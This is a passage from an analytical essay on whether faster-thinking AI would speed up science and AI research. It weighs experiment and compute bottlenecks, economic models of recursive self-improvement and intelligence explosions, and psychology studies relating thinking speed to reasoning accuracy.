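Halving the wait for experiments nearly doubles the overall speed-up, while making the mind another ten thousand times faster adds less than 1 per cent. The best reply to Kelly therefore rests on skill in choosing which experiments to skip, rather than on speed. That skill is part of what critics mean when they praise the patient testing of ideas. Speed may help indirectly, because a fast mind can put more thought into planning each experiment.

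Running experiments in parallel can multiply the number of discoveries per year even when it doesn't bring any particular discovery forward. The formula describes a single project, and a project that involves six years of waiting can't finish in less. But a thousand such projects can run at the same time. Within a project, parallel work saves time only where one experiment doesn't depend on the result of another.

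*Think Twice* also cites the Second World War, when it roughly estimates that innovation ran three or four times faster than before, although physical processes ran no faster. Examples include radar, jet aircraft and nuclear weapons. But engineers had begun work on some of these before the war, and governments then spent enormous sums on laboratories and factories as well as on scientists. The case shows that research can move faster than its usual pace, but it is poor evidence of what extra thinking could do by itself.

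The reply is weakest where it does rely on speed. It says that a mind running at ten million times human speed could experience all the time since the founding of Rome in about two hours, and would quickly gain profound wisdom. This is very close to the assumption critics object to. The mind would have more than two thousand years to think, but only about two hours' worth of new observations to think about.

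However, the reply has a point about patience. According to the reply, a machine researcher would have "perfect patience" and never lose alertness. A machine that thought a hundred times faster than we do would need that patience, since waiting six years for an experiment would be like waiting six hundred years for us.

### Amodei's marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and a former biologist, offers a more careful account of what extra intelligence could do. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he borrows the economists' idea of marginal returns, meaning what a little more of one input adds when the other inputs stay the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring another pilot. Amodei proposes that we ask the same question about intelligence, and he lists five factors that could limit its value:

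- the speed of the outside world, since cells, animals, hardware and people take time to respond, and many experiments have to follow one another;
- the need for data, as in particle physics, where researchers have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them;
- intrinsic complexity, since errors in predicting a chaotic system grow so quickly that far more computing power lets us see only slightly further ahead;
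- constraints from humans, such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials;
- physical laws, such as the speed of light.

The first two are essentially Kelly's objection, made here by Amodei, the head of a company that builds AI. He rejects the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days. He also rejects the opposite view, that it would add very little, because he expects the limits to loosen with time. Researchers could find ways to learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, or build the bigger accelerator.

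He imagines millions of copies of an AI model, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working at ten to a hundred times human speed. He guesses that they would produce the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. For a single project to speed up tenfold like this, p would have to be above 0.9 (about 0.91 if s were 100), so less than a tenth of the project's original time could be spent waiting.

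Amodei is optimistic because he thinks a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology. Most are tools and techniques, such as genome sequencing and the gene-editing method CRISPR. The same few people often make them, which suggests to him that skill matters more than long searches. Some could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

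The CRISPR case is good evidence that the missing input is sometimes an idea. But we know only with hindsight which of the many odd findings of the 1980s was worth pursuing, and scientists who succeed repeatedly may also have better laboratories. If the existing literature does contain many missed discoveries, a large increase in thinking power would probably bring a burst of results, and progress might then slow as researchers began to need new data.

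Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical about 100 years in one, even though the first would be at least as fast on average. These positions are compatible because he treats the wait for experiments as a fixed delay, whereas the formula treats it as a fixed share of the work. Researchers have to go through a certain number of rounds of experiment, each of which takes a certain time. If the shortest useful series of experiments took three years, nothing that depended on it could arrive within one year. Over ten years, though, a great many such series could run side by side.

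The economic version of the argument shows more exactly where the two sides differ. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into a physical sector and an intelligence sector. They combine the outputs of the two, P and I, with a standard formula that in its simplest form is

Y = [(1 − a)P^ρ + aI^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here Y is total output, a is the weight given to intelligence, and ρ measures how easily one kind of output can replace the other. If ρ is negative, the two are complements, and with P fixed, Y levels off as I grows. If ρ is between 0 and 1, they are substitutes, and Y can grow without limit. The formula for a partial speed-up is the special case in which ρ = −1, P = 1, a = p and I = s.

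Kelly in effect claims that ρ is negative for science, and his opponents reply that clever enough researchers can raise it. Kording and Marinescu assume complements in their main scenario, using a value that economists estimated for labour and capital in manufacturing. That estimate is a reasonable starting point for a factory but provides little evidence about a laboratory. They also accept that technology might gradually turn physical tasks into virtual ones, which would make the two sectors easier to substitute for each other.

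In the comments on the forum post *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, several readers think that Amodei underrates the ways round the limits he describes. One objects that he seems to assume that AI will stay just above the level of the best humans for 5 to 10 years, when it could go much further. Another quotes the footnote where Amodei says that AI will probably help build better AI, but that factors other than intelligence will limit the effect. This reader doubts that anyone can be confident that most of the bottlenecks are unavoidable, even with more intellectual labour than our civilisation has ever devoted to any topic. A third suggests that humanlike robots could make experiments at least ten times faster.

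Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around most limits eventually, so the dispute is about how soon that will happen. The readers mostly offer possibilities rather than evidence. A robot might do a technician's work in a tenth of the time, but the cells in the dish wouldn't grow any faster.

In *Levers for Biological Progress*, Niko McCarty of the publisher Asimov Press reports that copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, a routine part of molecular biology, takes up to a week. The bacterium *E. coli*, which biologists use to copy DNA, divides about every 20 minutes at best, and human cells divide about once a day. Biologists could switch to a salt-marsh bacterium that doubles every 9.4 minutes, or find ways to copy genes without living cells. So Kelly was too quick to treat the pace of living things as fixed, although the faster bacterium would only about double the speed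 of growth.

McCarty is less hopeful that simulation will replace experiments soon. Biologists often cannot predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in *E. coli* without trying it. More than a hundred scientists are working on a "virtual cell" that would answer such questions by computer, but they first need better data from real cells. Some delays are hard to foresee. One London laboratory took six months to discover that a project was failing because a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket.

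Amodei repeats his earlier definition of powerful AI in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published that June, he turns to the human constraints. He writes that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory process, and that without reform AI would overload the system. In 2024 he thought about a year might be enough for a drug that worked very well. He now wants regulators to decide what evidence they would need before accepting AI predictions in place of some tests. The predictions might replace toxicity tests on several animal species, trials of a wide range of doses, and some of the patients in comparison groups.

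Each substitution would raise p only if regulators agreed to it, so a cleverer machine could not raise p by itself. Regulators would also need to know that the predictions were reliable, and the surest way to check is to compare them with results from real trials.

### Mathematics compared with biology

Mathematical discovery needs little besides thought, so p should be close to 1. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Most of the results came from one fixed procedure, and each used about as much computing, on average, as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. No laboratory science has produced anything comparable as quickly.

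However, much of the checking still had to be done. OpenAI has translated some proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean version. A Lean proof is strong evidence that the reasoning is sound, but it doesn't show that a result is new or important. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others.

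The most famous claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that mathematicians had not yet confirmed them and that such reviews usually take months or years. The independent group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the findings. OpenAI had also not published its prompts, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge how the model reached the findings.

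So mathematics also has a bottleneck, which is the people who must check and understand proofs. If a proof would take a mathematician three years to find and referees six months to check, a machine that found it instantly would make the whole process only seven times faster. Lean can remove much of the remaining wait by having a computer check the proof, but mathematicians would still have to understand it themselves. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports the advisory group's view that people still need time to understand the work and fit it into existing knowledge. A machine could build on a verified theorem at once, so this time is a delay if the aim is to prove more theorems, but it is part of the work if the aim is for people to understand mathematics.

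AlphaFold, an AI system made by Google DeepMind, is a celebrated case of computing taking over from experiment in biology. It predicts the shapes of proteins, a problem much like the one the machine in Kelly's scenario was to solve in a few hours. Amodei counts it as perhaps the most powerful example so far of AI transforming biology. AlphaFold saves researchers a great deal of waiting, but it learned from protein structures that earlier experimenters had worked out over decades. OpenAI's mathematical results also build on earlier human work, but its model needed no experimental measurements to get from a problem to a proof.

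OpenAI was describing its own product, so its announcement is weak evidence about how much faster mathematics is now moving. Research on ageing shows the difference between the fields more clearly. Amodei thinks that biologists with powerful AI might double the human lifespan within 5 to 10 years, but he admits that they might not know by then whether they had succeeded. He hopes that biomarkers, which are measurable signs of ageing, would let researchers judge a treatment sooner. Researchers would first have to check that these markers predict how long people live.

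## AI researchers who think faster than people

AI research does not require living cells or particle colliders, so faster thinkers should face fewer delays there than in biology or physics. An intelligence explosion also depends on this research. But researchers still test most of their ideas by training models, which takes time and many chips. If machines that think many times faster than people took over the work, their rate of progress would depend on how much of the work is thinking and how much is running those tests.

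### Three companies with equal computing power

Greenblatt and Lifland's 2025 *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* tried to estimate the gain by comparing three imaginary companies. NormalCorp is like one of today's leading AI companies a few years from now. SlowCorp has a smaller staff, no outstanding researchers, and only a week to work. AutomatedCorp is NormalCorp after AI has taken over all of its research, with 200,000 copies of a system that matches the best human researchers and works fifty times faster.

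| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | median at a leading AI company | as at a leading AI company after rapid hiring | level of the world's 100 best |
| Chips (Nvidia H100s) | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
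| Chips per researcher | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

AutomatedCorp's fifty years are subjective time. In calendar time, it has one year and 10 million chips, just like NormalCorp. But its researchers work fifty times faster, so the chips seem to them to run at a fiftieth of normal speed, and the table lists only 200,000. The last row shows chips per staff member. With each column to the right, more thought goes into each experiment. Faster thinking accounts for only part of the factor of fifty. Working around the clock contributes a factor of three, and better coordination contributes some of the rest.

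Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so they expect at least another tenfold gain, with a best guess of twentyfold. Anyone who expects SlowCorp to be far slower than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp to be hardly any faster, has to explain why the returns to better and faster labour would run out at about today's level.

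They consider one such explanation themselves. A farmer with a hundredth of the water will grow much less wheat, but a hundred times more water won't help much if the amount of land stays the same. They doubt that AI research is like this, because the computing available to researchers grew more than ten-million-fold in the twelve years to 2025 and neither labour nor computing became useless. They also imagine aliens who think fifty times more slowly than we do and run the same thought experiment with themselves as NormalCorp. If the aliens concluded that faster researchers would add little, we could tell them they were wrong, and we may be in their position without knowing it.

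The formula for a partial speed-up, which limited the gains in laboratory science, shows how both intuitions about the companies could be right. Suppose that NormalCorp's researchers spend half of each project thinking and half waiting for experiments. If they thought fifty times more slowly, a project would take 25.5 times as long. If they thought fifty times faster, it would still take just over half as long as before. The gain would be much smaller than the loss, even though there is nothing special about the company's starting speed. The aliens would spend about 98 per cent of their time thinking, so they should expect a large gain from thinking faster, but their estimate would not apply to us. We would have to measure how we divide our own time between thinking and waiting, because we can't learn it from the thought experiment.

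### Methods that suit the present mix

Readers of the post raised several objections. One reader said that SlowCorp's researchers would have no idea what to do with 625,000 chips each. They could not even complete a large training run, because that takes longer than a week. Today's methods suit today's mix of labour and chips. The amount of computing has changed enormously over the years, but researchers had time to adapt. If AI had developed in a world of scarce researchers and abundant chips, training runs might finish in a day and software might choose most of the experiments. The reader thought that version of SlowCorp would do much better, but could not say how much.

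This weakens the symmetry, because part of SlowCorp's failure comes from the sudden change rather than from a lack of thought. AutomatedCorp would also face a sudden change, but its researchers would have fifty subjective years to devise new methods suited to plentiful thought and scarce chips.

Another reader doubted that using ten times as many chips could make a training run ten times faster. If it can't, SlowCorp would lack time for its computers as well as its people. Greenblatt and Lifland say we should ignore this difficulty, for instance by imagining that SlowCorp has 10 million chips that each run fifty times faster. The reader understood the instruction but found the difficulty hard to ignore. Since the argument depends on how badly we feel SlowCorp would do, a doubt that we can't set aside may distort our answer.

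A third objection is that a thousand AI research groups might duplicate each other's work, finding the same twenty insights fifty times over. Defenders of the argument replied that even assuming heavy duplication, having fifty times as many workers would be equivalent to a fivefold gain in speed, and AutomatedCorp's workers would also be fifty times faster. Speed has an advantage over numbers here because a researcher who finishes one idea before starting the next can build on the first, whereas fifty colleagues working at the same time cannot build on each other's unfinished results.

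The hardest objection to answer was that the scarce input may be experiments near the size of the largest current models, rather than computing in general. Researchers' computing has grown ten-million-fold, but the largest models have grown too, so a company can't run many more of these experiments than before. On this view, the history that Greenblatt and Lifland cite is no evidence of what happens when labour grows but the number of such experiments does not.

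Defenders replied that lessons from fairly large experiments ought to carry over to larger ones. They added that a company could design its best model for perhaps a thousandth of the computing power available to it, and run many experiments near that size. They estimated that this would set the company back about four years of progress in algorithms, which very fast researchers could make up. The objector agreed that this was a plausible strategy but doubted that researchers could learn enough from small experiments. For example, systems the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019, may have been too weak for experiments on them to show how to develop models that reason step by step or use tools.

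Another participant added that many ideas that help small models do nothing for large ones, or make them worse. But some past progress in algorithms has carried over to later models, since engineers still build on the transformer, a network design from 2017. Probably some lessons transfer and others don't, and the size of AutomatedCorp's advantage depends on the proportion that do.

### Whether thought can replace experiments

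Economists have tried to estimate that trade-off from what AI companies buy. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how much a company shifts its mix of two inputs when their relative price changes. If σ is 2 and wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing, the company will use 2 per cent more computing per employee. When σ is above 1, labour and computing are substitutes, so adding many more AI researchers could keep research effort growing on a fixed stock of chips, whereas when σ is below 1 they are complements and research effort levels off.

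On fixed hardware, if σ is above 1, an intelligence explosion will follow as long as research effort grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. If σ is below 1, an explosion on the same hardware requires each advance to make the next so much easier that even a constant number of human researchers would have set one off, a condition Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The data consist of 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In the first model, research needs computing of any kind, and the estimate of σ is about 2.6. In the second, research needs near-frontier experiments, as the reader of the SlowCorp post had suggested, and the estimate is −0.1. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra thinking is worth nothing without extra experiments.

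The two models give opposite answers because they use different prices for the same purchases. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as we would expect if computing can substitute for staff. But the largest AI models grew so quickly that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. If the companies were really buying experiments, they spent a growing share of their money on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they could not do without it.

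The data are too limited to decide between the models. The companies do not publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of what the companies used for training, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second model, this means assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the result could be badly wrong. The first model's result is also uncertain, because σ fell to 0.89, slightly below the dividing line, when they calculated the price of computing another way.

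### A half-year wait for every generation

Chips limit how many experiments researchers can run, but each training run also takes time. Training one of the most capable models can occupy large data centres for several months, according to *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought. In the speed explosion series, every doubling of speed takes the designers two years of their own time. Adding a wait for training changes the series completely.

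Suppose that each generation also has to wait half a year, by the world's clocks, before it can start work. The time needed for n doublings becomes

4(1 − 2⁻ⁿ) + 0.5n years.

The first part is the original series, which never exceeds four years. The second part grows by half a year with every doubling, so it has no limit. Ten doublings now take about nine years instead of four. For the tenth, the designers do two years of thinking in a day and a half of outside time and spend the rest of the half-year waiting. The machines' speed still grows exponentially, eventually doubling every six months, but it never becomes infinite at a finite date.

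If better algorithms also shorten the wait, the infinity can return. Forethought gives the example of a thirtyfold gain in training efficiency, which engineers could divide between a model that uses ten times as much effective computing and a training run that takes a third of the time. Suppose, more modestly, that every generation cuts the wait by a tenth. The waits then add up to no more than five years, however many there are:

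| Doublings | No wait | Half a year each time | Wait shrinks by a tenth each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 years | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 5 | 3.9 | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 9.0 | 7.3 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 14.0 | 8.4 |
| Limit | 4 | none | 9 |

So the mathematical singularity depends on whether the wait between doublings can shrink towards zero. In practice, the minimum wait matters more. If it were a day, machines would never reach infinite speed, but they would soon double in speed every day or so, leaving people little time to respond. If it were six months, people would have years to respond.

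With better judgement, researchers would need fewer training runs, but each run would take just as long. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents that choose which hypothesis to test next. He defines an agent's intelligence as its probability of picking the best available hypothesis instead of one at random. Every test takes the same time regardless of which agent chose it. An agent with a probability of 0.9 can be at most nine times faster than one with a probability of 0.1, even if good hypotheses are extremely rare. In simulations with slow tests, the advantage reached 8.9 times. But an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each test took one.

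The cap follows partly from Luuk's definition, because a probability cannot exceed 1. His best agent chooses perfectly among the available hypotheses, but it cannot invent a faster test. The simulation leaves out the possibility that researchers might find a way to learn from a week of training what others learned from six months.

### Diminishing returns and the number 1

Even with plentiful chips and short training runs, the researchers might run out of good ideas. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are warier and swim deeper. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold, and engineers kept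 doubling chip capacity every two years, as Moore's law predicts, only by adding money and staff. Thorstad argues that machines would meet the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem and not from who is working on it.

He also points out that Chalmers's main evidence for the proportionality thesis, the example of Turing, comes from the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries.

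Forethought agrees that ideas get harder to find, and asks whether they do so faster than the research workforce grows. In a simplified example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, so that the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If they instead take three papers and four and a half, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months if the pattern continued. Ideas get harder to find in both cases. The outcome depends on whether each doubling needs more or less than twice as many papers as the one before, because the number of researchers has also doubled.

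The returns parameter, r, expresses this as a single number. It is the number of times that software doubles when the total research done so far doubles once. If r is constant, each doubling of software needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. Twice as many researchers are available to do it, so

time for the next doubling = time for the last × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2.

When r is 1, the difficulty and the workforce both double, so every doubling takes equally long and progress is exponential. Each doubling takes longer than the one before if r is below 1, and less time if r is above 1. For example, each takes 35 per cent longer than the last if r is 0.7, and 63 per cent as long if r is 3.

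Falling research productivity is therefore compatible with an explosion, and Moore's law is a good example. Over the 43 years that Thorstad cites, chip capacity doubled about 21 times, while the research effort needed to sustain it grew roughly eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. That makes r about 5, well above the threshold. There was no explosion in chip capacity, because people designed the chips and the number of human engineers didn't double whenever capacity did. At these returns, a critic of the original speed series would be right that each doubling takes more thought than the last, but it would take only about 15 per cent more, and the series would end after 4.7 years instead of four.

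AI software might not give such high returns, and Forethought collects estimates from several fields, most of them by the research group Epoch AI:

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method of finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error, measured by the data needed | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logical puzzles | 3.5 |
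| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The figure for image recognition is the most relevant but is uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. The last figure is little more than a guess. Forethought raises the overall estimate to between 1 and 4, because these studies leave out new abilities and improvements that engineers make after training. It then cuts the estimate to between 0.5 and 2, because hardware was also improving throughout, and researchers with a fixed stock of chips might make less progress. Both adjustments are judgement calls. The final range includes values above and below 1, so either a fizzle or an explosion is possible, although Forethought considers an explosion at least decently likely.

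A fizzle could still be fast. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, software would improve about thirtyfold in ten months before it slowed down much. An explosion would also have to end, because r must fall to zero as software nears the physical limits of the hardware. Thorstad's argument is stronger here, since his claim is about growth that continues through many orders of magnitude. He mentions a 1960 model that extrapolated world population growth and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and forecasters cited in his paper expected the population to level off at around 11 billion. The example is a fair warning about extrapolation, but it doesn't show whether AI would slow down just above the human level or far beyond it.

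### More code, but not as many more products

Programming is a large part of AI research, and AI now makes it much faster, so programmers offer some evidence about where the delays move. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. The company counted pull requests, the sets of changes that programmers submit for colleagues to check before the changes become part of the product. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. It compares each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and corrects for changes among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same.

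The company came close to its target only in the tenth month. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer began using AI, then kept rising with practice and doubled after about nine months of use. Working extra days explains at most a fifth of the gain. The developers chose when to start, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The company was also an unusually favourable setting, with no limit on how much AI its staff could use.

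Meanwhile, each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests. Automated reviews soon covered more of them than human reviews did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that the company had to undo or repair did not rise. The slower human checks may have been catching little, or design mistakes may take longer to appear than the study lasted, and the number of pull requests would be the same in either case.

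Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, follow the work further, from code to finished products. Using data on more than 100,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub, they matched developers who had adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Autocomplete tools raised coding activity by 40 per cent. Adding agents that work alongside a programmer brought the total gain to 140 per cent, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180 per cent. But MIT Sloan reported in September that these developers started only 50 per cent more projects and published 30 per cent more releases. App stores received somewhat more new apps, but people did not download or use more apps overall.

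Downloads are a poor guide to research, because users have limited attention and a new app may replace an old one. The gap between code and releases is more informative. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which makes the two strong complements. If they contributed equally at first and human effort stayed fixed, even unlimited AI effort would raise output by only 26 per cent. This limit would not apply to a company like AutomatedCorp, where AI also does the human part.

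*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) presents an economic model that separates two ways AI can add to research. Efficiency gains get more AI work out of each chip, while capability gains reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. The model assumes that the tasks are complements, so running the same AI faster brings less and less benefit while people still do the rest. AI that can take over another human task removes part of this bottleneck. The model does not account for the possibility that a shortage of chips for training or experiments could stop an intelligence explosion.

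### How strong the feedback is in 2026

The most direct estimate for AI research itself appeared in September. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. Full automation is not enough, because ideas could get harder to find or some other input could run short. In their model, progress accelerates by itself if

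return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1.

The first factor is essentially the r of the previous estimates. They put it at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort, counting both people and chips, have each roughly tripled every year recently. For the third factor they use 6.5, based on how much training compute it takes to raise a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The second factor therefore has to be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index must make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive.

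Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports that the actual gain has been about 9 per cent per point since AI coding agents appeared. The product of the three factors is then about 0.6, which is too low for acceleration to sustain itself. But they think the gain per point has been rising recently, and they do not rule out that the product will reach the threshold soon.

The result is sensitive to the first factor. One of the studies they list found that algorithms were improving tenfold a year rather than threefold. If research effort still only tripled, r would be about 2.1, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, and 9 per cent would be enough. But research effort may now be growing much faster than they assume, and if more effort is going into the same progress, the return is lower. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding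 had grown a hundredfold in six months.

The 9 per cent figure is also uncertain because it depends on people's reports of their own productivity. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic reported a figure of about four times in its documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, and its engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues find the upward trend clear but the size of the gains hard to interpret. Given the gap between code and releases, the line count probably greatly overstates the gain in research.

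They also expect AI to help most where results are quick and inexpensive to check. Software can measure within minutes whether a new piece of code runs faster, but finding out whether a new network design is better may take a long and expensive training run. Progress could therefore come in spurts, as AI quickly improves the parts that are easy to test and then has to wait for test results on the others. Some of the easily tested parts also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses a chip at half its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as fast, however quickly the AI improving it thinks.

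## People who take longer over hard problems

Since the late nineteenth century, when Francis Galton measured the reaction times of large numbers of people, psychologists have studied whether people who think faster also reason better. People who respond faster on simple tasks generally do. Der and Deary (2017), in *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age*, tested 2,196 people from the Glasgow area, aged about 30, 50 or 69. In the simplest task, participants pressed a button as soon as a zero appeared on a screen. In another, they pressed whichever of four buttons matched the digit on the screen.

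People who scored higher on a test of general intelligence reacted faster in both tasks. The correlation between score and reaction time, on a scale from −1 to 1, was about −0.3 for the one-button task and about −0.5 for the four-button task. But the intelligence test allowed only ten minutes for 65 questions, so the test itself favoured quick people.

One explanation, which researchers have pursued since the 1970s, treats the brain as a computer. As *Binet's Error* describes it, everybody runs essentially the same mental program, and people with faster processors finish sooner. If this explanation were complete, speeding up an ordinary person's brain should raise their test scores. In *Faster, but not smarter*, Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018) tried to do this in a double-blind experiment by giving people nicotine through the skin. According to a conference abstract, *Faster equals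 smarter?*, the nicotine had no significant effect on intelligence test scores. Schubert and colleagues suggest that some structural feature of the brain may make people both quick and intelligent. But they tested only a few dozen people, and the result was not far from significance (p = 0.078), so they could have missed a modest effect.

### Slower answers to harder questions

The link between speed and intelligence can reverse when questions get harder. Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023), in *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, analysed data on 1,176 adults from the Human Connectome Project, an American study of brain connections. The participants had taken a matrix reasoning test, in which they had to work out the rule behind a pattern. The test has 24 increasingly hard questions and no time limit, and it ends after five wrong answers in a row.

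People who answered more questions correctly also took longer over their correct answers, with a correlation of 0.72. This could simply be because better solvers get further into the test, where the questions take everyone longer, so Schirner and colleagues compared the times question by question. Higher scorers gave correct answers faster than lower scorers on the first eight questions, but more slowly on the other sixteen. They were somewhat faster on separate tests of simple mental speed, so they were not slow in general.

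The comparison covers only correct answers, and a weak solver who gets one of the hardest questions right may well have guessed, which takes little time. Part of the difference could therefore be between solving and guessing. Still, *An IRT–Multiple Indicators Multiple Causes (MIMIC) Approach as a Method of Examining Item Response Latency*, by another team, reports a similar reversal on a different test. People who answered quickly were more likely to be right on easy questions, while people who took longer were more likely to be right on hard ones.

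Evidence from children is more mixed. In *Faster ≠ Smarter*, Tancoš, Chvojka and colleagues (2023) gave 514 Czech schoolchildren, about ten years old on average, a computer game with 29 balance puzzles and no time limit. The children had to work out how strong each kind of sea creature was, then choose a group that balanced the one on the other side. The researchers estimated each child's ability and each puzzle's difficulty, allowing for lucky guesses.

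The more able children took about as long as the others when they answered correctly. They took longer only when they got a puzzle of moderate or high difficulty wrong. These effects were small, and a more able child could still finish the whole test sooner by making fewer slow mistakes. The results undermine the belief that clever children answer quickly, but they do little to show that thinking longer helps, since the extra time ended in wrong answers.

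Tancoš and colleagues suggest that more able children might be more persistent, or might plan before they answer. They add that persistence could instead help some children become more able. The time children took also depended on the puzzle's difficulty. They spent about 33 seconds on a puzzle that exactly matched their ability, and less on puzzles that were much too easy or much too hard.

### What the brain models did

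Neither study shows that taking longer improved anyone's answers. To look for a mechanism, Schirner and colleagues built computer models of the brains of 650 of their participants. Each model had 379 regions, with connections based on that person's brain scans. The researchers adjusted the balance between excitation and inhibition in these connections until activity in the model's regions rose and fell together in the same pattern as in the person's brain.

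They then attached a small decision circuit to each model. The circuit has two groups of simulated neurons, one for each option, and chooses the option whose group first reaches a firing rate of 40 times per second. The correct choice was the option that received slightly stronger evidence. Models of people with higher matrix scores chose correctly more often and took longer to decide. In separate tests of the circuit, more synchronised input to one of its two parts made it slower and more accurate.

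Bernstein Network's *Intelligent brains take longer to solve difficult problems* (2023) publicised the result by claiming that brains with less synchrony "jump to conclusions". The researchers observed this in the models, not in people. They never tested the models on a matrix problem, and choosing between two inputs is very different from working out a hidden rule.

Schirner and colleagues' brain measurements are less impressive than their simulations. Synchrony between brain regions correlated at only 0.13 with the time participants took over correct answers, which accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation, and it did not correlate significantly with general intelligence. The strongest results come from averages over groups of participants, where individual differences largely cancel out. For example, the groups' matrix scores correlated at 0.77 with the accuracy of their models.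 Across the 90 ways to attach the decision circuit, higher matrix scores went with slower decisions in 57 but with greater accuracy in only 19.

Schirner and colleagues acknowledge that their mechanism may be one of infinitely many that could explain the data. They conclude that faster thinking is not necessarily better, and that what matters is being able to switch between fast and deep thinking to suit the problem. The measurements on people fit this conclusion fairly well, because the same people answered easy questions quickly and hard ones slowly.

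### Faster machinery and shorter deliberation

Psychologists often explain the trade-off between speed and accuracy with the drift diffusion model, which describes a choice between two options. Evidence builds up unevenly until it reaches one of two thresholds, and the person then answers. Let x be the balance of evidence so far, starting at zero, with the right answer at +z and the wrong one at −z. In each short stretch of time, dt, the balance changes by

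dx = a dt + σ dW.

The drift, a, is the average rate at which evidence moves towards the right answer. The second term is random noise of strength σ, which sometimes pushes the balance to the wrong threshold. If a and σ are both 1, the formulas in Srivastava, Holmes and Simen (2016), *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes*, reduce to

error rate = 1/(1 + e^(2z)) and mean time = z × tanh(z),

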